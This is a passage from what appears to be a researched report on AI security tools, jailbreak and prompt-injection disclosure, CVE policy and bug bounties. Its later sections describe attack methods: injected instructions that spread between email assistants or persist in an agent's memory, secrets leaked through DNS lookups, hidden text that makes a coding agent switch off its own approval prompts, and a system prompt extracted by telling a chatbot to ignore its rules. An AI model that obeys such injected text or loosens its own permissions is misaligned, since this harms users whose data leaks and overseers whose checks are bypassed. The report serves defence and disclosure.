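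Snyk also treats large-scale scanning through the standard service as abuse and blocks accounts that do it, so researchers who want to scan thousands of servers have to ask the company first. Hasan and colleagues used MCP-Scan for their much-quoted figure on tool poisoning, and a larger repeat of their study would now need permission from the company whose scanner it would be testing. Snyk has a fair reason for the rule, since it pays for the language models, but outside measurements are badly needed because such scanners raise many false alarms. *MalTool* (2026) tested several detectors on harmless real-world tools. Two of its authors inspected 200 of the tools that one detector had flagged and found no explicitly malicious behaviour in any of them.

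Companies can also run Agent Scan regularly on employees' computers and have it report to Evo, Snyk's commercial platform, so the free scanner helps Snyk find paying customers. Snyk accepts bug reports from the public but not code contributions.

### The end of LLM Guard

LLM Guard is a guardrail that lets developers choose from 15 checks on the user's messages and 20 on the model's answers. One check replaces names and card numbers with placeholders before the model sees them, and another restores them in the answer. The startup Laiyer.ai trained LLM Guard's prompt injection detector. In Help Net Security's *LLM Guard*, one of the tool's creators said they had planned from the start to sell a cloud version. The project later passed to Protect AI.

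The detector's reported accuracy varies greatly with who measured it. The *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* reports 99.99% on the makers' own evaluation set. Hugging Face's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* tested the next version on 116 messages from a different collection and reports 67.2%. That version raised no false alarms but caught only 36.7% of the attacks, consistent with 22 out of 60. The tester was promoting a retrained detector and had trained it on the same collection, so its score of 81.7% is flattering. Even so, the original detector missed most of the attacks in an unfamiliar set of fairly ordinary injections.

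The last release of LLM Guard, version 0.3.16, came out on 19 May 2025, the month after Palo Alto Networks announced it was buying Protect AI. The owner archived the project on 9 July 2026, according to *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post by Ben, a competitor. Huntr's bounty for open-source software had closed nine days earlier.

People were still using LLM Guard, which had 269,747 downloads in 30 days that June, according to pepy.tech. Automatic installations inflate such numbers, but many applications evidently relied on a filter that had gone a year without an update. Old filters are worse than most old software because attackers keep inventing new wordings that the detector wasn't trained on.

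The licence let others continue the work. PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails* describes a fork whose maintainers have replaced components with known vulnerabilities. In *LLM Guard*, Cankurt advises new users to choose another guardrail, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails.

### Vulnhuntr follows the input

Vulnhuntr, which Dan McInerney and Marcello Salvati of Protect AI presented in October 2024, looks for ordinary software flaws rather than weaknesses in models. It uses a language model, preferably Anthropic's Claude, to search Python code for places where untrusted input could do damage.

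Such flaws often span several files. Suppose a website lets visitors download reports. One file contains the function that receives the name of the report, and another contains the function that opens it. Neither looks dangerous alone, but if nothing checks the name along the way, a visitor can ask for any file on the server. A program can't simply hand over all the code, because early models could read only a limited amount and, as McInerney told Help Net Security's *Vulnhuntr*, irrelevant code made them miss flaws or imagine them. So Vulnhuntr works in steps, which PyPI's *Vulnhuntr* describes:

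1. The model summarises the project's introduction, to learn what the software is for.
2. Vulnhuntr sends it a file that handles outside input, and the model lists possible flaws. On the website, it might suspect path traversal.
3. Vulnhuntr asks again, with instructions written for that type of flaw.
4. The model requests code it hasn't seen, such as the function that opens the report, and Vulnhuntr supplies it. They repeat this until the model has followed the name from the visitor's request to the opened file.
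5. The model explains its reasoning, writes an example attack and rates its own confidence. The documentation considers a flaw very likely at 8 or above.

Protect AI said at the launch that the tool had already found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws. The company's list of examples covers eight projects, all AI software, including ComfyUI, Langflow and Ragflow. In Ragflow, a visitor could make the server run code by entering a crafted name for a model provider. The finds were useful, but they are of types already common in huntr's records. The list omits false alarms, so readers can't tell from it how often a high confidence score was right.

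The documentation also invites users to submit their findings to huntr for money. Protect AI owned both a program that wrote plausible reports and the site that paid for correct ones, while the maintainers did much of the checking. Vulnhuntr can't bear much of the blame for the flood of reports that followed, since reporters had plenty of other language models to choose from. But releasing a tool with an unmeasured error rate and a link to a bounty was a disservice to volunteer maintainers.

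#### Bug-finding tools that test their own guesses

Vulnhuntr analyzes only Python, looks for seven types of flaw and never runs the code, whereas the newer tools do. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a programmer who had added faulty networking code to the OpenBSD operating system in 1998 tested whether an ordinary model could find the bug. The workflow lets a model form a theory by reading the code, then requires a small program that triggers the flaw and treats any finding without one as noise. The first attempt, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, went off track because the instructions and the system's notes weren't good enough, which suggests that the software around the model matters a great deal.

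The Dutch security company Hadrian released OpenHack under the MIT licence in May 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenHack* (2026), its agents can run commands inside a coding tool, and a person approves their steps. The bank Capital One followed with VulnHunter. According to SourcePulse's *VulnHunter*, the tool tries to disprove each suspected flaw before reporting it and has separate steps for repairing the code and checking the repair. The models have also improved greatly, from the 2024 version of Claude that Vulnhuntr first used to Claude Mythos 5.

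A tool that tests its own guesses does work that maintainers previously had to do. HeroDevs writes that the share of valid reports at curl, whose developers ended their bug bounty in January 2026, had dropped from one in six to one in 20 or 30. Three months later the situation had changed, and curl returned to the platform it had left. HeroDevs sells support for old software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but curl's return is a good sign.

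Google Cloud warns that attackers can hide instructions in code comments, telling an agent to ignore a flaw or send out passwords. Such instructions could make Vulnhuntr produce a wrong report, but they could do more serious harm if the agent can run commands in a terminal.

### Who profits from a free tool

NVIDIA and Microsoft also use their free tools to sell other products. NVIDIA's NeMo Auditor, which customers can try in early access, runs garak's probes, according to Rubinlake's *Garak*. Microsoft (2025) built PyRIT into a testing agent on Foundry, its platform for AI applications. But the two tools have different origins from the vendors' products. Microsoft says that PyRIT started in 2022 as a collection of scripts for its own red team, and garak was Leon Derczynski's project before it moved to NVIDIA. The people who write each tool also need it for their work, which is probably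 a better guarantee of maintenance than a public promise.

garak also helps vendors who never contribute to it. NVIDIA's *garak* says that many companies have built successful products on it. Their customers may not know this, and unless the company has replaced the detectors, a paid report could contain the same errors that Erez and colleagues found in the free program.

Anyone can read garak's prompts, repeat a test on the same version and swap one judge for another, which is how the Fujitsu researchers measured the errors. Nobody outside Qualys could do the same with TotalAI, the closed product it used to test DeepSeek. PyRIT's library of ways to disguise a prompt, from leetspeak to audio, also saves companies from collecting known techniques themselves.

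An open licence preserves these benefits only if the published code includes the tool's main functions. LLM Guard ran entirely on the user's computer, so when its owner lost interest, volunteers could take over the whole tool. Agent Scan's code is also free to copy, but much of the detection runs on Snyk's servers, so a fork would have to rebuild that part.

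## Whether a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability

A single run of garak can produce hundreds of successful jailbreaks, probably none of which would get a CVE number, while one path traversal bug found with Vulnhuntr usually would. Most of this difference comes from the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, and people who work on AI security disagree about whether the definition should treat the two differently.

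### Four cases and one definition

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Under the rules in force since 25 August 2026, CVE Numbering Authorities should ignore behaviour that has no effect on security, and must not base a decision solely on the product's use of AI.

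A memory bug in a model server easily meets this test. The flaws in NVIDIA's Triton let an outsider read and overwrite the server's memory.

A prompt injection that leaks email also meets the definition of a security vulnerability. EchoLeak could let a stranger obtain a company's data, and the definition applies whether an attack begins with persuasive English or a malformed request.

If a user merely tricks a chatbot into writing instructions that its developer forbids, the user sees nobody else's data, changes nothing on the server and doesn't interrupt the service. The user breaks only the developer's rules about what the model may write, though these are arguably a security policy, especially if they exist to prevent cyberattacks. CNAs should not count a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation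 contains a specific bug. Safety training and guardrails are good examples of such detection. The bug in the Guardrails library that let an attacker's code run would therefore count, but a reworded request that slipped past one of the library's filters would not.

A hallucination, such as a court case that a chatbot invented, fits the definition even less, because it involves no attacker or exploit.

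| Case | Breached boundary | Fixed version | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bug in a model server | An outsider reaches the server's private memory | A new release | Normally works every time |
| Prompt injection that leaks email | A stranger reads an employee's data | The developer can close the leak, but the model can still be fooled | Works often, depending on the wording |
| Jailbreak that yields forbidden text | None outside the user's own conversation | At best, a change that blocks one technique | Works in some share of attempts |
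| Hallucination | None | None | Unpredictable |

Companies check CVE records against the software they run, so a record must name at least one affected product and should name the fixed versions. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that this works badly for models behind an online service, because users often can't see which version they are using and nobody can reproduce the problem after a repair. EchoLeak had the same drawback but still received a CVE number. CNAs should also number a vulnerability whether or not a fix exists.

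Reproduction is a harder problem because people expect a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is nearly useless to the developer but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. By that standard, a report of a single forbidden answer is nearly useless too. A template such as Policy Puppetry is closer to a general method of bypassing the model's restrictions, though its success rates on OpenAI's gpt-oss models were low.

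Attacks on machine-learning models have been treated inconsistently, as two cases from 2019 show. Scores from Proofpoint's email filter helped outsiders build a copy of its model, and the issue received a CVE number. The company Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, and CERT/CC published a note about it, but it received no CVE number.

### OpenAI's policy and CWE-1427

OpenAI, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy of 20 November 2025 and directs people to separate channels for them (OpenAI, 2025).

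OpenAI's policy also generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers, which may matter more to vendors. A leak like ShadowLeak, which happened on OpenAI's servers, would probably not get a number, although Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak in similar circumstances. The policy is understandable because customers can't install a fix for OpenAI's servers, but it is in tension with the CVE Program's rule that a CNA must not base its decision solely on whether a product runs in the cloud.

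OpenAI also pays for some flaws that don't meet the CVE definition. Its Safety Bug Bounty, opened on 25 March 2026, covers prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). This threshold is arbitrary, but it gives finders a clear target. Jailbreaks are also out of scope here, though OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties focused on particular harms, such as help with biological weapons.

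Prompt injection now has an official category, CWE-1427, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of mistake, whereas the CVE catalogue lists individual flaws in products. CWE-1427 covers software that builds prompts from outside text in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing a user's input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and the CWE classes it as a kind of command injection.

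*Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page by Luxembourg's computer security centre, CIRCL, listed 29 CVE records that cited the category in mid-November 2026. The whole catalogue had about 327,000 records in April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), so fewer than one record in 11,000 cites it. This count understates the number of prompt injections in the catalogue because CNAs can choose another category, and the category's entry includes a warning that jailbreaks and indirect injections may belong elsewhere.

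Some of these records resemble those for other vulnerabilities. The one for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI tool, lists version 2.53.0 as fixed and links to the fix. Another record, in CIRCL's database, covers GitLab, a site for managing software projects, where a prompt injection could expose a private issue. It gives three ranges of affected versions and a severity of 6.4.

Others are harder to justify. In November 2026 VulnCheck, acting as a CNA, assigned a CVE number to a flaw in a monitoring program called REMS, whose chat assistant would reveal its hidden system prompt to any logged-in user who told it to ignore its rules. Anthropic doesn't treat revealing the system prompt as a cybersecurity risk in Claude. VulnCheck scored the REMS flaw 4.3, near the bottom of the "medium" range, because the prompt could help someone write better attacks but revealing it isn't itself a breach.

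The CVE Program's AI Working Group, formed in August 2024, drafted a guide to AI flaws and told the CVE Board (2025) in October 2025 that most of them arise in applications, not in models. According to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, the group's early view was that a prompt injection shouldn't get a CVE number if it merely evades detection, but can get one if it leads to an ordinary security failure, such as the exposure of personal data.

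### A pilot for flaws that AI finds

In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, the US agency that funds the CVE Program, said that AI companies should be better represented in it. The programme that followed is not about adding jailbreaks to the CVE catalogue.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI developers assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in other people's software. The pilot is planned to last six months and end with a review. Participants must supply reproducible evidence, have a person check each finding, look for duplicates and suggest a fix where feasible. Participants may not assign a number if the affected product's developer is itself a CNA. Otherwise, they may do so after 72 hours if no other CNA has acted.

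These conditions address the complaints that maintainers made about huntr's reports and repeated at the CVE Program's forum in July. They would also exclude some technically correct findings. A participant shouldn't assign a number if outsiders could reach the flaw only in an installation that the developer doesn't support. Anyscale made roughly this argument about Ray. The pilot doesn't change the definition of a vulnerability, so a jailbreak of a participant's own model has the same status as before.

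### What 264 companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines how AI companies handle reports from outsiders. The researchers took 264 companies from Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories and searched for each company's reporting rules on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. They sorted the relevant passages by theme, and two researchers who separately sorted a sample of 100 agreed closely.

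They also counted how many policies explicitly accept or reject each type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Accept | Reject | Share that accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a closed model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

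The companies draw much the same line as the CVE Program, accepting what violates a familiar security goal and mostly rejecting what produces bad text. But the percentages come from few policies. Only 11 of the 264 companies took a position on jailbreaking, and if one of the eight that rejected it changed its mind, the share accepting it would rise from 27% to 36%. The data end in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Companies whose policies don't mention AI may still fix AI flaws, as Cursor did with a prompt injection flaw in its agent.

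Of the companies that excluded AI flaws, eight wanted proof of a security impact, seven called the behaviour expected, five said nobody could reproduce it reliably, and only two said they couldn't patch it. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only "a user's own session" and partly because a complete fix may be infeasible.

Most companies that pay for AI flaws price them the same way as other flaws. Of 33 bounties with public prices, 20 used one price list for both, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less.

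Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accept reports about such content. The true gap is probably smaller, because the incident database relies heavily on news stories, which are more likely to cover a chatbot insulting people than a leak that was quietly repaired. The researchers recommend that companies at least track this content and let outsiders study the data, but don't insist that bug bounties cover it.

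### Mozilla's price list for jailbreaks

Mozilla takes the opposite approach from OpenAI. Its bounty programme 0DIN pays for flaws in other companies' models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and $15,000 for stealing a closed model's weights, while huntr offered up to $3,000 for a flaw in a model file. 0DIN also lists a $100 reward for extracting a system prompt, but has switched it off for every model on the list.

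0DIN has found practical substitutes for the features of security vulnerabilities that jailbreaks lack. Under its terms, updated on 2 October 2026, a jailbreak must be new and work on the latest generation of models, and staff try to reproduce it within two weeks. If two people submit the same serious jailbreak within seven days, they share the bounty. After agreeing a contract with the finder, 0DIN contacts the developer, who can ask for the full report.

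0DIN gives developers up to 120 days before it publishes a flaw in an application, which is the usual kind of fixed deadline. It publishes a flaw in a model only once it decides that mainstream models have largely overcome the problem. This keeps working prompts away from attackers, but a model developer who ignores a report faces no deadline, and a jailbreak that nobody fixes could stay secret indefinitely.

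The public index on 0DIN's website lists 31 disclosures, 29 of them jailbreaks. All but one of those jailbreaks work on several models. Many have titles that hint at how the request is disguised, such as "Patent Litigation Framing" and "Hex Recipe Book". Mozilla also uses the submissions commercially. 0DIN sells a scanner and a feed of new threats, and offers to test customers' chatbots with attacks its researchers have confirmed.

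### Would CVE numbers for jailbreaks help?

Both sides of the debate often cite SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form becomes a command to the database behind it. Piao and colleagues describe a view in which only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks customers' data is a vulnerability whether the target is a database or a language model. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the database is working as designed and that the fault is in the application that passes on unchecked text. Still, people on either side would assign a CVE number to an application that leaks data, and neither argument supports assigning one to a model for writing a forbidden paragraph.

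The outcome argument is harder to apply to jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills. The US government considered the bypass of Fable 5 serious enough for export controls, so it clearly saw the outcome as a security matter. But the victims of such a jailbreak would be the owners of other computers, and the attacker would still need a flaw in their software. CVE records describe damage to the product that has the weakness. A severity scale for jailbreaks, like Anthropic's draft, can more directly measure how much a jailbreak helps attackers.

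Developers often object that they can't patch a model like code, but this objection is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI told bounty hunters that model security issues are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Cattell and colleagues list retraining, redesign or a narrower purpose as possible remedies, all of them slow. However, Anthropic took only weeks to train a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Ordinary software often gets imperfect repairs too, as four more ways around Keras's safe mode showed.

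NVIDIA raises a better objection, that a CVE number should help users find and fix a particular problem, not repeat that all models are open to a known kind of attack. The CVE Program recommends separate numbers for products that don't share the vulnerable code, so HiddenLayer's list of models affected by Policy Puppetry could have produced as many as 21 records, and customers could have done nothing about any of them except wait for the next model. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so the conclusion suits it, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned in training, because users can identify the bad file and delete it. The same reasoning would apply to a backdoor like HiddenLayer's ShadowLogic.

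A public catalogue could also help attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that published findings can point them to weak systems and effective techniques, especially if an attack works on several models or on open-weight models that nobody can patch centrally. It recommends publishing overall results, versions and broad types of attack, with cleaned-up examples. A CVE record doesn't need more detail than that, since it only has to identify a flaw, not explain how to exploit it. The risk is therefore a reason to withhold prompts, but only a weak reason not to give jailbreaks CVE numbers.

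Without a reporting system, jailbreak prompts that researchers keep secret may never reach the companies whose models they affect. *ADVERSA*, a 2026 study of jailbreaks over long conversations, tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It withholds the successful prompts, which is reasonable, but its author also notified none of the three companies, saying the techniques were widely known and involved "no novel technical vulnerability". Even if that is true of the techniques, the companies might still have wanted to know which wordings worked.

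Customers also lose out, because those that rely on vulnerability scanners don't hear about weaknesses without a CVE number. Zafran, which sells security software, calls this a dangerous blind spot and advises companies to treat such weaknesses as real exposures. That is good advice for an AI application that can leak data. For a bare model, a buyer would learn little from a list of jailbreaks, because every model would have one. Comparable success rates, or estimates of what a jailbreak costs, would be more useful for choosing between two models.

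### Separate reports for AI flaws

Several researchers would rather build a parallel system than stretch the CVE definition. Cattell and colleagues propose to record "flaws", meaning unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. Developers would have to publish that purpose in more detail than they do now, an independent panel would settle disputes, and the results would go into a catalogue called Common Flaws and Exposures. Hallucinations could qualify, depending on the product's purpose. Regularly inventing cases would be a flaw in a chatbot sold for legal research but not in one sold for writing fiction. A developer could avoid reports by describing its product vaguely, though the proposal partly addresses this by letting the scope grow to include common uses that the developer hadn't foreseen.

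In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and many AI researchers didn't know the developers' channels existed. Someone who found a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models had to fill in several different forms.

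FLARE-AI is a single form that produces one report for many recipients. It also asks for details beyond the model's name. Developers told the researchers that they need the version, the mode and how the user reached the model, since Claude, for instance, is available on a website, through an API and inside products such as Cursor. These details would fill in much of what is missing from a typical jailbreak report, though recipients would still decide for themselves whether to act.

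*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that sort reports by tags. Meta, for example, could subscribe to everything tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to everything about cybersecurity. The paper also calls for legal protection for testers who act in good faith. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), on AI coding agents, suggests recording dates instead of the version that fixes a weakness. Its proposed record states when someone first saw the weakness, when someone last confirmed it, who is responsible for it, and what evidence would show that it is gone. That suits a hosted model, which can change without a new version number.

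A catalogue of AI flaws is easier to start than to maintain. The AI Vulnerability Database, run by a non-profit group, gives AI flaws their own numbers. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries there, all from 2022 and 2023. CVE Numbering Authorities add more than 40 entries to the CVE catalogue on an average day.

### Credit for the finder

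A CVE number gives an AI security vendor credit that customers and journalists recognise and can count. HiddenLayer can assign these numbers as a CNA, but it has to apply the same definition of a vulnerability as every other CNA, and its Policy Puppetry jailbreak is unlikely to meet that definition. Under the rules, however, a CNA that can't decide after an honest effort should assign a number, and the CVE Program must consider changing its rules if a consensus forms around a type of issue.

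The definition rewards vendors who go beyond a forbidden answer and show what an attack does to an application. This incentive is useful because developers learn more from seeing an agent send out passwords than from a screenshot of rude text. Such work doesn't always result in a CVE number, and HiddenLayer's hidden-instruction attack on Windsurf received none.

The procedure also slightly favours vendors who publish early. While a flaw is unpublished, the finder has to dispute a developer's denial. Once it is public, a supervising organisation in the CVE Program must decide the matter itself if the developer is a CNA and refuses to assign a number or doesn't respond within 72 hours. The same applies if the developer has announced in advance that it won't assign one, as OpenAI has done for most flaws on its servers. A vendor can therefore get a ruling sooner by publishing, which works against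 coordinated disclosure.

0DIN offers credit for jailbreaks, but on terms that suit individuals better than companies. Finders can't disclose a jailbreak until 0DIN publishes it, so a vendor couldn't announce its result in the week of a model's release. People who have a business relationship with the affected developer can't take part, which would exclude a vendor whose customers include that developer. Most vendors will probably keep announcing jailbreaks on their own websites, where they choose the name, date and severity label.

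## Vendor research compared with academic and independent work

University researchers, government institutes, non-profit groups such as FAR.AI and independent bloggers look for flaws in the same AI products as the vendors. Most of them have no guardrail or scanner to sell. They overlap with the vendors, though. Invariant Labs grew out of a university, and the best-known academic paper on prompt injection lists a company affiliation for two of its six authors.

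### Who published first

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Earlier prompt injection researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

Greshake and colleagues built small test applications on GPT-4 and attacked them. In one attack, an email assistant received a message with hidden instructions, read the user's address book and forwarded the message, spreading it like a computer worm. In another, the model saved the attacker's instructions in its long-term notes, and they took effect again when the model read those notes in a later conversation. A third attack made the model fetch new commands from the attacker's server before it answered each question.

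Vendors later carried out similar attacks on commercial products. EchoLeak also began with an email, Varonis's CoSnitch planted instructions in Copilot's memory, and Rubrik's ChatMate let an attacker keep sending prompts.

Microsoft's Bing Chat was the only real chatbot that Greshake and colleagues attacked at length. They got it to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. They used web pages stored on their own computer so that no one else's chatbot would find the instructions. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, where Aim Security found EchoLeak two years later. Aim's work was an important addition because it got past defences that a homemade test application didn't have.

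Academics also claim firsts. Greshake and colleagues called their subject "a completely uninvestigated attack vector", but they also wrote that it was a "grey area" whether they had found a wholly new vulnerability. Vendors' announcements rarely include such doubts.

Automated searches for jailbreaks also began mainly in universities. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published a program that finds gibberish strings that jailbreak models. That December, researchers from Yale and the vendor Robust Intelligence published *Tree of Attacks*, a method in which one language model writes and refines prompts for another, so the attacker doesn't need the target's weights. Since then, the vendors' main contribution has been speed. Cisco, for example, published its test of DeepSeek's R1 eleven days after the model's release.

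| Attack | Early publication | What AI security vendors added |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Attacks that got past the defences of commercial products |
| Automated jailbreaks | Zou and colleagues, 2023 | A method that needs no weights, and quick tests of new models |
| Tool poisoning | Invariant Labs, 2025 | The name, the first demonstrations and a scanner |
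| Unsafe model files | Marco Slaviero of SensePost, 2011 | Scanners, ways around them and malicious files found online |

Tool poisoning, a special case of indirect prompt injection, is the only one of the four that an AI security vendor published first. Vendors tended to report gaps in model file scanners a few at a time, while Liu and colleagues, who are academics, searched for them systematically.

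### Johann Rehberger's month of bugs

In August 2025 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a report on AI security almost every day. *Wrap Up*, on his blog Embrace The Red, lists 29 posts about 15 named products, from ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules to smaller coding agents such as Amp and Cline. He had also found the 2024 email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that resembled EchoLeak.

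One post concerned Claude Code, which asks the user before it runs most commands. A few commands ran without permission because they seemed harmless, including some that look up a website's address. But the website's owner can run the server that receives the lookup. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent look up a name that began with a password and ended with the attacker's domain, and the password would then appear in the attacker's records.

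Another post described how hidden instructions could make GitHub Copilot edit a settings file to turn on a mode that let it run commands without asking. Amp had a similar problem. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarised the first 15 posts and found the same patterns in many of them. The agents read text written by strangers and had some way to send data out, and several could change their own permissions. These patterns are easier to see when one person tests many products in a row.

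Rehberger also published before at least one vendor, describing in August 2025 how prompt injection leaks developers' secrets from Windsurf. HiddenLayer's advisory about hidden instructions that made Windsurf send out secrets followed in October. HiddenLayer may have found the problem independently, as Elad Beber did with another flaw in the series.

According to Willison, developers fixed some of the flaws, but "in an alarming number of cases" they had done nothing after 90 or 120 days. Willison thought most of the unfixed flaws couldn't be repaired without making the tool much less useful. In 2022, Willison had warned that some systems perhaps shouldn't exist until somebody had a robust solution to prompt injection.

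Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) listed exposing unresponsive companies among its aims. A vendor that hopes to sell to those companies has less reason to embarrass them. Publishing an unfixed flaw also informs attackers, but it at least lets users protect themselves when the developer won't act.

Such work is limited by one person's time and money. Testing one agent, Devin, cost Rehberger $500, and after the last post the blog went back to a slower schedule. Independent researchers can be showy too. Rehberger coined the term "AI Kill Chain" and ended the month with a demonstration of an AI virus.

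### Which flaws attackers used

Attackers have mostly used simpler flaws than the ones that made headlines. In 2026 CISA added several flaws in AI software to its catalogue of flaws with confirmed exploitation:

- One in Langflow, a visual tool for building AI workflows, on 25 March, according to the security company Expel.
- Another in Langflow in early August. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes it as a way for attackers without an account to run code.
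- The Ray flaw on 17 August, probably the missing login.
- Flaws in LiteLLM, which connects applications to many models, in the automation tool Kestra and in Starlette, a Python library for web services, on 2 September.

eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists a flaw in JFrog's Artifactory in the September batch too. JFrog, which found many of the flaws in model files and MCP software, had become a target itself.

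General security companies often found the exploited flaws. Bishop Fox, which tests companies' defences, reported that Ray had no login. In March 2024, Oligo Security gave the name ShadowRay to attacks on exposed Ray clusters that had begun about six months earlier. Horizon3.ai, which sells automated attack tests, published details of a Langflow flaw in April 2025, and CISA confirmed attacks on it the next month. AI security vendors, academics and huntr's researchers appear much less often in this list.

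Ray and Langflow have nearly the same fault. Both are designed to run code for their users, and both failed to check who was making the request. Expel describes six serious Langflow flaws, none of which requires an attacker to trick a model. Three are missing logins, and another let a malicious website act on behalf of a user who had Langflow open in a different browser tab.

Expel tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products and says that 4.2% of them have "exploit evidence". This figure is much weaker than it sounds. The evidence can be a published proof of concept or a high score in a system that predicts attacks. For Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, one of the three listed flaws has a huntr report as its evidence, which describes a flaw and not an attack. Expel lists 33 flaws in ten products that have 770 CVEs between them:

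33 / 770 = 4.3%

This is so close to 4.2% that the headline figure probably comes from the same ten products. Nine of them have exactly three flaws in the list, so Expel seems to have picked the top three for each. The percentage would then depend on how many flaws Expel chose to list, not on how many flaws attackers had used.

CISA's catalogue errs in the other direction because it lists only flaws with CVE numbers and reliable evidence of attacks. It added the Ray flaw almost three years after the first attacks. Prompt injections that steal data may also leave few traces on the victim's own computers, as ShadowLeak would have. A lack of known attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety for later flaws like EchoLeak than for a bug in a web server.

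Vendors have an advantage over universities because they can see attacks on their customers' systems. But their publications can also help attackers. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers think criminals may be using AI mainly to analyse fixes, announcements and published proofs of concept. If so, a detailed post could give them a starting point for attacking anyone who hasn't installed the update.

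### Whose findings others used

Citations are a poor way to compare the groups, because academics habitually cite papers and most vendors publish on blogs. A more useful measure is whether other people built on a finding. Li and Gao tested the attack that Invariant had named, as did Hasan and colleagues. Ubicloud still used Zou and colleagues' gibberish strings to test a model in 2026. Chen and colleagues used Policy Puppetry only as a baseline.

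Two public lists include work from every group. OWASP has ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language model applications since 2023, and its list for MCP includes tool poisoning. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has case studies of Greshake and colleagues' attack on Bing Chat, a ChatGPT leak that Rehberger demonstrated, ShadowRay, and the 2019 attacks on Cylance and Proofpoint. Many ATLAS entries describe researchers' own demonstrations, so an entry means that a case is instructive, not that it did much damage.

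Whether developers fix a flaw depends more on its type than on who reported it. Keras's developers fixed both the flaws found by academics in Milan and the one found by HiddenLayer, and picklescan's maintainer fixed the flaws JFrog reported. But flaws in how agents handle text from untrusted sources often stayed open, whether Rehberger or a company found them. Piao and colleagues found that AI companies' policies for such reports lagged behind academic research and real incidents in addressing AI flaws.

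### Old models and unreported flaws

Academic studies can be out of date by the time readers see them. Brokman and colleagues tested red-team tools on GPT-4o and other 2024 models. Most measurements of tool poisoning also come from models that developers have since replaced. Online preprints shorten the delay, but careful work still takes months, and a team that scores answers by hand cannot match Cisco's 11 days.

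Some academics also skip reporting flaws to developers, the step that helps users most. The *ADVERSA* researcher told none of the three companies about the successful jailbreaks. But Greshake and colleagues informed OpenAI and Microsoft, and the Milan team went through coordinated disclosure. Vendors sometimes skip this step too. HiddenLayer's Policy Puppetry post doesn't mention any report to the developers.

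University work isn't always more rigorous. Academics produced both the lopsided comparison of attacks on Llama 2 and the 5.5% rate for tool poisoning. The main difference is that academics usually describe their methods in enough detail for others to notice such problems, unlike Enkrypt AI in its report on R1.

### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

AI has made ordinary software flaws much easier to find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November. It also gives a count from the website CVE.ICU of 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck estimates that researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

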